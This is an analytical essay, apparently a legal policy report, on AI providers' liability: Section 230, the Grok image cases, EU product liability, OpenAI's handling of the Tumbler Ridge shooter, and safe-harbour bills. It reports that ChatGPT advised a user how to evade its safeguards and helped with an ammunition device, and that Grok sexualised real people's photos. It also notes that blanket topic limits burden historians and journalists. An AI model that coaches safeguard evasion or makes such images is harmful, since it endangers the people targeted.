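None of these schemes solves the problem that the company chooses what to reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside auditors with access to confidential information, because companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in many industries. An auditor could sample conversations that the provider never flagged to see what the provider's reports had left out. The provider would also need some protection for what the auditor found, or it would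 have a reason to keep the auditor away from the logs.

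## Do existing immunities cover AI providers?

Section 230 doesn't cover material that a company is responsible for creating, even "in part", and a chatbot's answers come from the provider's own model. Courts have not yet decided how this applies to chatbots. In August 2026, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described protection for generative AI features as a question courts would soon have to address.

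### Who wrote the answer?

Courts usually use the "material contribution" test, which the Ninth Circuit appeals court set out in a 2008 case against Roommates.com, to decide whether a company helped to create unlawful material. The flat-sharing site made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide who saw which listings. The court held that this contributed materially to the alleged housing discrimination, but that the site kept its immunity for whatever users chose to write in an open comments box. A company therefore meets the test only if it contributed to what makes the material unlawful, and merely helping someone to write it is not enough.

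How much of the content a chatbot contributes depends on the request. If a man pastes in a letter accusing his neighbour of theft and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, the accusation is his. If he asks whether the neighbour has a criminal record and the chatbot invents a conviction, the model has supplied all of the defamatory content. A phishing email is harder to classify, because the user supplies the plan to defraud and the model writes the deceptive words.

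The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue for immunity because, they say, a generative tool is neutral. Its output depends on what the user types, and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This argument suits a phishing email much better than an invented criminal conviction, which the user never asked for. It also fits poorly with how companies train chatbots to refuse some purposes and accept others.

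If a provider lost its immunity because of that training, the law would repeat the Prodigy mistake of penalising precautions. Crowell & Moring advises companies that want the strongest claim to immunity to avoid prompt designs and defaults that steer outputs based on their content, as many safeguards against misuse do. The firm also recommends documenting guardrails against invented facts, so it is not telling companies to abandon all safeguards. But a provider that followed the first recommendation strictly would have a reason to weaken its safeguards against misuse.

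Another argument for immunity is that a chatbot only recombines other people's writing from its training data. According to an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim didn't exist before the chatbot made it. A Reason article goes further and treats the chatbot as the speaker of whatever it says.

In 2023, Section 230's two sponsors both commented on AI output. Chris Cox said the law would be no defence when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, and Senator Ron Wyden said it should not protect tools of this kind. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at a Supreme Court hearing that year. None of these remarks binds a court, and judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute 27 years after passing it. The statute's words "in part" are a stronger reason to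 expect that it doesn't protect AI output.

Congress has not clarified whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude it, and that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting. The bill's failure is weak evidence about existing law, because a legislator could oppose it to preserve an immunity or because he thought none existed.

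### Rulings, settlements and pending claims

The early chatbot cases have mostly avoided the question. The table shows where the main ones stand.

| Case | Subject | Outcome so far | Ruling on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Defamation by ChatGPT | OpenAI won, May 2025 | None |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Teenager's suicide | Most claims survived, May 2025; settled, January 2026 | None |
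| *Starbuck v. Google* | Defamation by Bard | Claims survived, July 2026; pending | None reported |
| *Forrest* and *Bouck v. Meta* | Adverts altered by Meta's AI tools | Claims survived, 2024 and 2026 | Immunity depends on the facts |
| Class action against xAI | Sexual images made by Grok | Procedural rulings only | None yet |

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact. It also treated OpenAI's extensive work on reducing such errors as evidence that the company had not been negligent, whereas Prodigy's precautions had counted against it in 1995.

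*Garcia* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that a federal judge in Florida allowed claims including wrongful death to proceed and dismissed one for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design. The defendants relied on free speech rather than Section 230, and the judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

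Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. The companies preferred paying to going to trial, but the settlements don't show that a jury would have found them liable.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit against Google over its Bard chatbot's claims that he had committed sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck had dropped a similar case against Meta, so that case produced no ruling on those questions either.

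Courts have come closest to ruling on AI output under Section 230 in cases about advertising. In *Forrest* and *Bouck*, a federal court in California distinguished publishing an advertiser's material from using AI to enhance or revise it. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the court in *Bouck* assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and decided only that the claims could continue, and that the decision doesn't bind other courts. The same court found in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a website keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate users' posts. A host therefore has less reason to fear losing immunity when it uses AI to look for misuse than when it uses AI to write.

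Many other claims are pending. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal campaign group, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Families have also sued the company over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and a widow over another at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow also disputes a free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

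Quinn Emanuel observes that plaintiffs do better when they challenge a system's design than the publication of someone else's words. Dickinson proposed making a similar distinction the rule for all online companies. Immunity would block claims over harm that a company could prevent only by moderating content, and allow claims over harm that it could prevent another way, such as by redesigning an app. For chatbots, this rule would allow a claim that the model should have refused a request, but perhaps not a claim that the company should have read its users' conversations. Providers would then have a legal reason to build safer models, but little legal reason to search for the people misusing them.

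### Grok: host and generator

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users publicly on X, which belongs to the same group. In January 2026, a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day, she found that Grok had altered it and posted the result, according to court filings described in KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*.

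X hosted a woman's photograph, and would also be a host for another user's request that Grok undress her. The altered image is different because Grok made the change she objects to. If someone else reposts it, X is displaying a user's post, but the picture is arguably still the company's own work. Putting the chatbot and the platform in separate companies could make the repost easier to defend, but it would not reduce the harm to the woman.

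Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often users got Grok to make sexualised images of real people. They sampled about two million of Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as successful requests for sexualised images of real people. A human annotator checked every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. The figure is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

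All of this happened after xAI restricted the feature on 8 January, so the restriction did not end the misuse. The study can't show how much the restriction helped, because it has no comparable figures from before. It also leaves out private conversations, and only one person checked the flags. The researchers' definition covers more than most laws do. About 42% of confirmed cases involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body, while others put the person in a revealing costume or changed her pose.

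The results also suggest that detection would have been useful. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, so 687 cases (45%) followed an earlier one by the same user. Banning users after their first case could have prevented up to 687 cases, if xAI had caught every case immediately and no banned user had opened a new account. Human review would have been essential, because 42% of the software's flags were wrong.

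The women's class action is still at an early stage. In September, a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued over images of them as minors, and their case could test the immunity (Miller 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230*). On 23 November, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies, arguing that they harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot (Rankin 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*).

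xAI has meanwhile sued a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* Grok makes, describes its claim against a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to generate CSAM. The lawsuit is consistent with the view that responsibility lies with the person who types the request. But the user's liability doesn't rule out the provider's, since a court can hold both responsible for the same harm.

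States can also avoid some of the uncertainty by regulating the tool itself. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned technology that adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists free speech as xAI's only ground for challenging the law. The court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, so the ruling doesn't establish that the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

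*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before that decision. This is some evidence that the threat of penalties affects how a company designs its product, but not that it leads to more detection. A company can comply with such a ban by disabling a feature, much as Craigslist closed its personals section.

### Hosting and product liability in the EU

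The Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for information "provided by" a user and stored at the user's request. This covers the files and prompts people give a chatbot, but less clearly the chatbot's answers. A provider has a better claim to be a host when it lets users publish content, such as in a public image gallery or a library of custom chatbots, although even then the model rather than the user may have generated the unlawful part.

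According to the preamble of the EU's AI Act, AI systems can form part of intermediary services, such as search engines. The provider of a chatbot that searches the web could therefore have duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) without being protected from liability for the chatbot's answers. In early 2026, the European Commission opened a DSA investigation into X, citing the risks of integrating Grok into the platform. The investigation concerns X's duties as a platform, so it need not settle who is liable to a person shown in an image Grok generated.

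In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in reply to simple requests. The ruling concerned copyright and was open to appeal, and a court might decide differently if a user had worked hard to obtain the unlawful answer.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. While software is under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

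The rules on disclosing evidence may affect detection the most. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A provider therefore gains less from having no records of misuse than it would if the victim had to prove everything.

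The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, so it is little help to most phishing victims. A woman whose picture Grok altered would need to show medically recognised harm.

It is also unclear how far the directive covers deliberate misuse. If a product defect and a criminal's actions together cause an injury, the criminal's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. But the victim must first prove the defect, and the preamble takes foreseeable misuse into account only when it is "not unreasonable", giving as examples misuse by children and inattentive machine operators. A company could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot to resist a determined criminal.

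Harmful advice raises a further difficulty because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice might count as defective software or merely as a source of bad information.

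### What liability remains without immunity

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongful harm outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under US law. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If it is a product, stricter product liability claims would be possible. California bars defendants from arguing as a defence that the AI acted autonomously.

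Negligence law generally protects people from physical injury much better than from financial loss or distress. The earlier phishing example, in which negligence gave the provider a return of $780 for catching the fraudster, assumed that the victims could sue. If the provider owes them no duty of care, it pays nothing for missing the fraud and loses $20 by looking for it, just as it would under full immunity. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases in which an AI system does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

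The incentive is stronger for violence, since a provider can owe damages for an injury that reasonable precautions would have prevented. But Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and so wants regulators or independent experts to check that they do both. Damages also matter less to a company that can't pay them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the company's technology to survive under licence.

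The value of any new AI safe harbour therefore depends on the harm it covers. If providers got immunity from injury claims in return for publishing a safety plan, they would lose one reason to prevent violence, so the plan would have to prevent more violence than the threat of lawsuits does now. Providers face so little liability for phishing that offering them immunity would give them almost no reason to do anything in return.

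## Has detecting misuse exposed AI providers to lawsuits?

OpenAI faces at least 38 lawsuits in a California federal court over a user whom its systems had flagged. In June 2025, the company banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT for conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. No court seems to have decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report her. But the claim that OpenAI should have called the police would be much weaker if nobody at the company had read the conversations.

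### From the flag to the lawsuits

OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian mass shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Employees then reviewed the conversations. OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police but did not, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

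The company's stated policy allowed that decision. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published that August, said that the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. To respect users' privacy, OpenAI did not refer those who threatened to harm only themselves.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia says the attack wounded 27 others. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting her first account.

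The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot three times, had sued in British Columbia in March. Seven suits followed in San Francisco in April, including one on Maya's behalf. People who had been at the school filed 30 more on 2 September. The provincial government sued later that month. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

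The September complaints allege more specifically that the investigations team found a credible threat to real people and wanted to call the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the department in charge of public relations overruled it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a complaint that makes part of this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. OpenAI denies the allegation.

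The company has also defended the chatbot's behaviour in a motion to dismiss the lawsuits (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

| Allegation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Public-relations officials overruled the safety team | The head of that department had no part in the decision, and public relations was not a factor |
| ChatGPT reinforced Van Rootselaar's violent thoughts | It refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times |
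| Updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content | She disliked the updates, said she would use another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less |

The 1,800 refusals are hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered, because a few such answers could matter more than all the refusals. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional, and had suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

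The refusals could also help the plaintiffs. If many of them occurred on the second account, a lawyer could ask why they never led anyone at OpenAI to look at that account.

### When does knowing about a threat create a duty?

American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. A train passenger who overhears two men planning a robbery can stay silent without owing the victim anything. Plaintiffs normally have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI's flag and review help them do so. But foreseeability alone is rarely enough, so they also have to show why OpenAI in particular had a duty to act.

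One possible reason is a special relationship between the company and the dangerous person. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (California Supreme Court, 1976). A student told a psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her. The court held that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim.

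California later narrowed this duty by statute. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has made a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Even then, a small safe harbour rewards acting on the threat by protecting therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" does. The comparison is weak in some ways, because a therapist has professional training and meets a limited number of patients in person, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. However, some people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and the company can read the conversation and close the account. The plaintiffs' best answer may be that OpenAI's investigators were trained to assess threats and, if the allegations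 are true, had already judged this threat credible.

Even then, the plaintiffs might have to show that the victims were identifiable. A threat against a named former girlfriend clearly meets that condition. A threat against the pupils of a particular school might, but general descriptions of shootings probably would not.

A closer relationship with users could also discourage reporting. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers whose assistants invite people to rely on them for months owe those users loyalty and care, much as a trustee owes a beneficiary. The company would owe these duties to the user rather than to a possible victim, so it might need a stronger reason to report a user.

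A company can also take on a legal duty by starting to protect people. If a hotel hires a lifeguard, parents may stop watching their children in the pool, so the hotel can be liable if the lifeguard is careless. Under the usual rule, a company that protects people carelessly can be liable if its carelessness increases the danger, if it has taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or if someone has relied on its protection.

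This argument looks difficult for the Tumbler Ridge families to make. Nobody in the town is likely to have relied on OpenAI's monitoring, and banning a user doesn't obviously make her more dangerous. The families could reply that the ban led her to open an account OpenAI didn't know about, and so it lost track of someone it had already identified as a risk. But a company that never monitored its users would not have been watching her either.

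The plaintiffs must also show that a report would probably have prevented the deaths. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have visited once and found no grounds to do more. Eric Goldman, a law professor who is sceptical of the lawsuits, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear. He sees the cases as mainly about free speech.

The effect of these rules on detection depends on whether courts consider only what the company knew or also what it should have known. If the duty begins only when a reviewer concludes that a user is dangerous, a company can avoid it by employing no reviewers. That would not protect the company if the duty also covered threats that a reasonably careful provider would have found. Under *Tarasoff*, the duty covers both situations, but courts judge what a therapist should have known by the standards of the profession. Chatbot monitoring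 has no comparable standards yet, so what a reviewer actually concluded may matter more in practice.

### What the judge has decided

The federal court has not ruled on any of these arguments, as far as public reports show. In September, OpenAI asked it to dismiss the cases so that they could go ahead in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. If OpenAI succeeds, a Canadian court might decide the duty question under its own negligence law, and *Tarasoff* would matter much less.

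OpenAI later filed the motion arguing that it had no duty to warn. A less redacted version became public on 7 December, several weeks after the filing, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all the quoted conversations secret. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US law on electronic communications. As The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports, she noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The press had already published many of the messages. She allowed the parties to black out practical advice on making weapons and references to other people, and gave them two weeks to make proposals about the complete chat logs.

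The ruling concerns public access, so it doesn't suggest that OpenAI will lose the case. But it increases the risk that stored conversations will damage a sued company's reputation long before a trial. Plaintiffs in very different cases can also use them. In a copyright dispute with newspapers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

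Those logs exist whether or not anyone looks for misuse, unlike a reviewer's notes or records of a debate about calling the police. Companies could keep monitoring but write less down, as some do after data breaches.

### Is a company allowed to call the police?

The US law that OpenAI cited, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally prohibits companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages. Section 2702 allows a company to give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

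Section 2707 gives a company that relies in good faith on statutory permission a complete defence, whether the user sues under the Act or another law. The emergency exception permits a report but does not require one. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) adds that the Act sets no specific safety standards, so each company sets its own.

The exception is easier to apply when a threat is specific. If a man writes that he will shoot his former wife on Friday, the emergency is obvious. A teenager who describes shootings for weeks without mentioning a date may be just as dangerous, but it is harder to argue that her messages require disclosure without delay. The Act also defines a government body as a US federal, state or local one, so it is doubtful that the exception would have covered sending Van Rootselaar's messages directly to the Canadian police.

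The Act may not apply to chatbots. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had shown neither that the Act covers ChatGPT nor that OpenAI was unable to consent to disclosure. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent, and OpenAI is arguably the recipient of messages to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, a provider doesn't need the emergency exception, but it may lose the good-faith defence if a user sues for breach of privacy or contract. Congress could remove this doubt by stating that the exception and the defence both cover AI providers.

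### What OpenAI changed

Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister responsible for AI, promising to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and be more open about its referrals. By April, its policy had changed from "may refer" to a plain statement that it notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. In some sensitive cases, OpenAI may also contact other people better placed to help.

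The firmer wording could create legal risk. If the police or a school relied on OpenAI's promise, a future victim would have a better argument that the company had undertaken to protect people. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer the word "may", even if the company intended to report every serious case.

In October, OpenAI announced further limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. This applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. OpenAI also plans stricter limits on weapons information for users it believes are under 18, and wants ChatGPT to be able to end conversations in which someone is fixating on violence.

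These limits can prevent harm without anyone at OpenAI learning about a particular user. But they also affect historians, journalists and worried parents who want to understand an attack, much as over-removal affects people who post lawful content.

### Does the case teach companies not to look?

A company reading about Tumbler Ridge could conclude that it should avoid reviewing conversations, so that it can more easily say it didn't know what a user planned. OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case is that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It can't say this as easily about Van Rootselaar, whose conversations its staff had read and whose account it had banned.

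However, the Florida lawsuit was brought even though the provider hadn't known about the misuse. Before the 30 new complaints in September, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm. Many plaintiffs, including the Tumbler Ridge families, argue that the chatbot itself was defective, a claim that doesn't depend on whether an employee read the conversations. A company that stopped looking for misuse would weaken one argument against it but miss chances to prevent deaths that lead to lawsuits.

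The opposite conclusion is that a company should act on what it finds. If OpenAI had called the RCMP in June 2025, the families could hardly accuse it of concealing a threat, even if the police had failed to stop the attack. This conclusion is the more sensible one for a company that already reviews conversations, because reporting a serious threat costs little and staying silent can be very expensive. It is less persuasive for a company that has not started reviewing them, because that company has to expect its reviewers to misjudge some cases. The same expectation is why a knowledge-based rule lowered the private return on detection in the phishing example.

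OpenAI's behaviour fits the second conclusion better. It has not announced any reduction in monitoring, and it reported more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. But this is weak evidence about the effect of liability. OpenAI was also under pressure from the Canadian government and the press, and might have made the same changes without the lawsuits. Its referrals could have risen because it found more threats, reported a larger share of them or gained more users.

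A large company in the middle of a scandal is also the one least able to stop looking for misuse. A small provider that read about the case and decided against hiring reviewers would have no reason to announce the decision. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be more informative if it included the number of conversations that people reviewed, because a fall in that number could be a sign that OpenAI was avoiding looking for misuse.

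Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants laws that require companies to report violent threats. Such laws would make companies report the threats they find, but wouldn't by themselves make companies look for them. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires a host to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Like the US duty to report CSAM, this duty applies only once the company is aware of the material. It covers chatbots only if their providers count as hosts, which is uncertain.

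### When the report is wrong

Some reports alert the police to real danger. In spring 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man in Florida who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), investigators received two months of his messages and went to check that the woman was safe. She had kept screenshots of threatening and abusive messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

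The police could confirm that threat because he had also been contacting the woman. Many people who write violent things to a chatbot have done nothing else. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who faces a serious criminal charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. Prosecutors evidently took Anthropic's report seriously, but the charge doesn't show that she would have hurt anyone.

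Companies sometimes report threats they doubt are credible. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found that Anthropic had filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and the company gave the police users' identifying details even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible. Anthropic was the possible victim in these cases, so it may have been more cautious than it would be about threats to strangers.

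Legal incentives could make such reports much more common. Suppose a court would order a provider to pay $10 million if a user seriously injured someone after the provider had read the user's threat and not reported it. If a report costs $200 in staff time and carries no legal risk, the provider saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of seriously injuring someone is above 1 in 50,000. Nearly everyone it reported near that threshold would be harmless. It could also save money by reading fewer conversations. A duty that applies only to threats a provider has read can therefore encourage companies to review too few conversations and to report too many of the users whose conversations they review.

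Limiting the duty to serious threats against identifiable people, as California does for therapists, would prevent many of these reports. It would also miss some future attackers who never name a target. Whether to limit the duty this way depends partly on how often reports turn out to be baseless, which OpenAI has not published for its 200 referrals.

The harm isn't limited to people the police visit. APPSO warns that users may censor themselves if they think a company is watching, so someone with violent thoughts might not mention them to a chatbot that could have suggested professional help. Nobody knows how many people do this, because there is no record of conversations that never took place.

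A company that bans someone by mistake can restore the account on appeal. It can't undo a mistaken police report in the same way, because by the time it admits the error, officers may already have searched the person's home or spoken to their employer.

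## What AI safe harbours exist or are proposed, and what do they require?

Some existing laws and current proposals give legal protection to AI companies that publish safety documents, pass an outside body's checks or find their own violations. Very few of these laws and proposals require a company to look for misuse once people are using its model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure a "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of ordinary liability. The immunity is meant to make companies more open about their practices by preventing plaintiffs from suing over what they reveal. The table includes Dean Ball's proposal, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for private bodies to certify developers.

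| Law or proposal | What earns protection | Claims it blocks | Status | Must the company look for harm after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report | Lawsuits over catastrophic harm | Stalled in May 2026 | No |
| Federal RISE Act | Publishing a model card and specification | Lawsuits over errors in professional use | Introduced in June 2025 | No |
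| Ball's plan | Certification by a licensed private body | Lawsuits over users' misuse | Proposal | Only if the certifier requires it |
| Texas AI law | Finding a violation through testing, feedback or review | State penalties under the same law | In force since January 2026 | No, but looking can earn the defence |
| Colorado's first AI law | Finding and curing a violation while following a risk framework | State action over discrimination | Replaced before it took effect | No, but looking could have earned the defence |
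| Utah's chatbot law | Filing a safety policy and following it | State licensing claims | In force since May 2025 | Yes, in effect |

### Publishing safety documents

Illinois SB 3444, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield developers of the largest AI models from liability for "critical harms". It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also involve either someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

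Most everyday misuse falls outside this definition. A fraudster who writes phishing emails with a chatbot directs it himself, so the bill would not affect his victims' claims. The threshold can also remove liability when the harm is greater. If a terrorist used a model to make a chemical weapon and seriously injured 99 people, the victims could try to sue the developer under ordinary law, but if he seriously injured 100, the bill could block all their claims.

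To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must publish a safety protocol and, when it releases the model, a summary of its test results. The protocol covers matters such as testing, risk thresholds and protection against theft of the model. A developer that runs the model itself must also describe how it will monitor for critical harm and respond. However, the developer only needs to have followed the protocol "prior to the release", so it could promise to screen conversations for requests about nerve agents and cancel the screening a week after release without breaking this condition.

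A victim could argue that cancelling the screening was reckless, but recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The best evidence of that would be alerts the developer had received and disregarded, and a developer that had switched off its screening would have received fewer of them.

The bill offers several alternatives to its documentation requirements. A developer needs no new documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by letting a federal agency test its models, or by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for monitoring after release, so the EU route looks more demanding. But the bill grants protection for agreeing to those requirements,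 and doesn't state what happens to a developer that agrees and then breaks them.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on its public policy, warned that a patchwork of state rules could create friction without making anyone much safer. That is a reasonable argument for common rules, which states can adopt without granting immunity.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law doesn't usually consider a company's state of mind when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. Requiring proof of intent or recklessness therefore holds developers to a very low standard.

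The obvious comparison is nuclear power, where US operators face strict liability backed by industry-funded insurance pools. According to PPC Land, those pools paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, because insurers would then have to estimate the risks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped draft bills increasing developers' liability, doubts that the whole nuclear model would transfer to AI. Governments know roughly which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but there is no agreement on which rules would prevent harm from AI.

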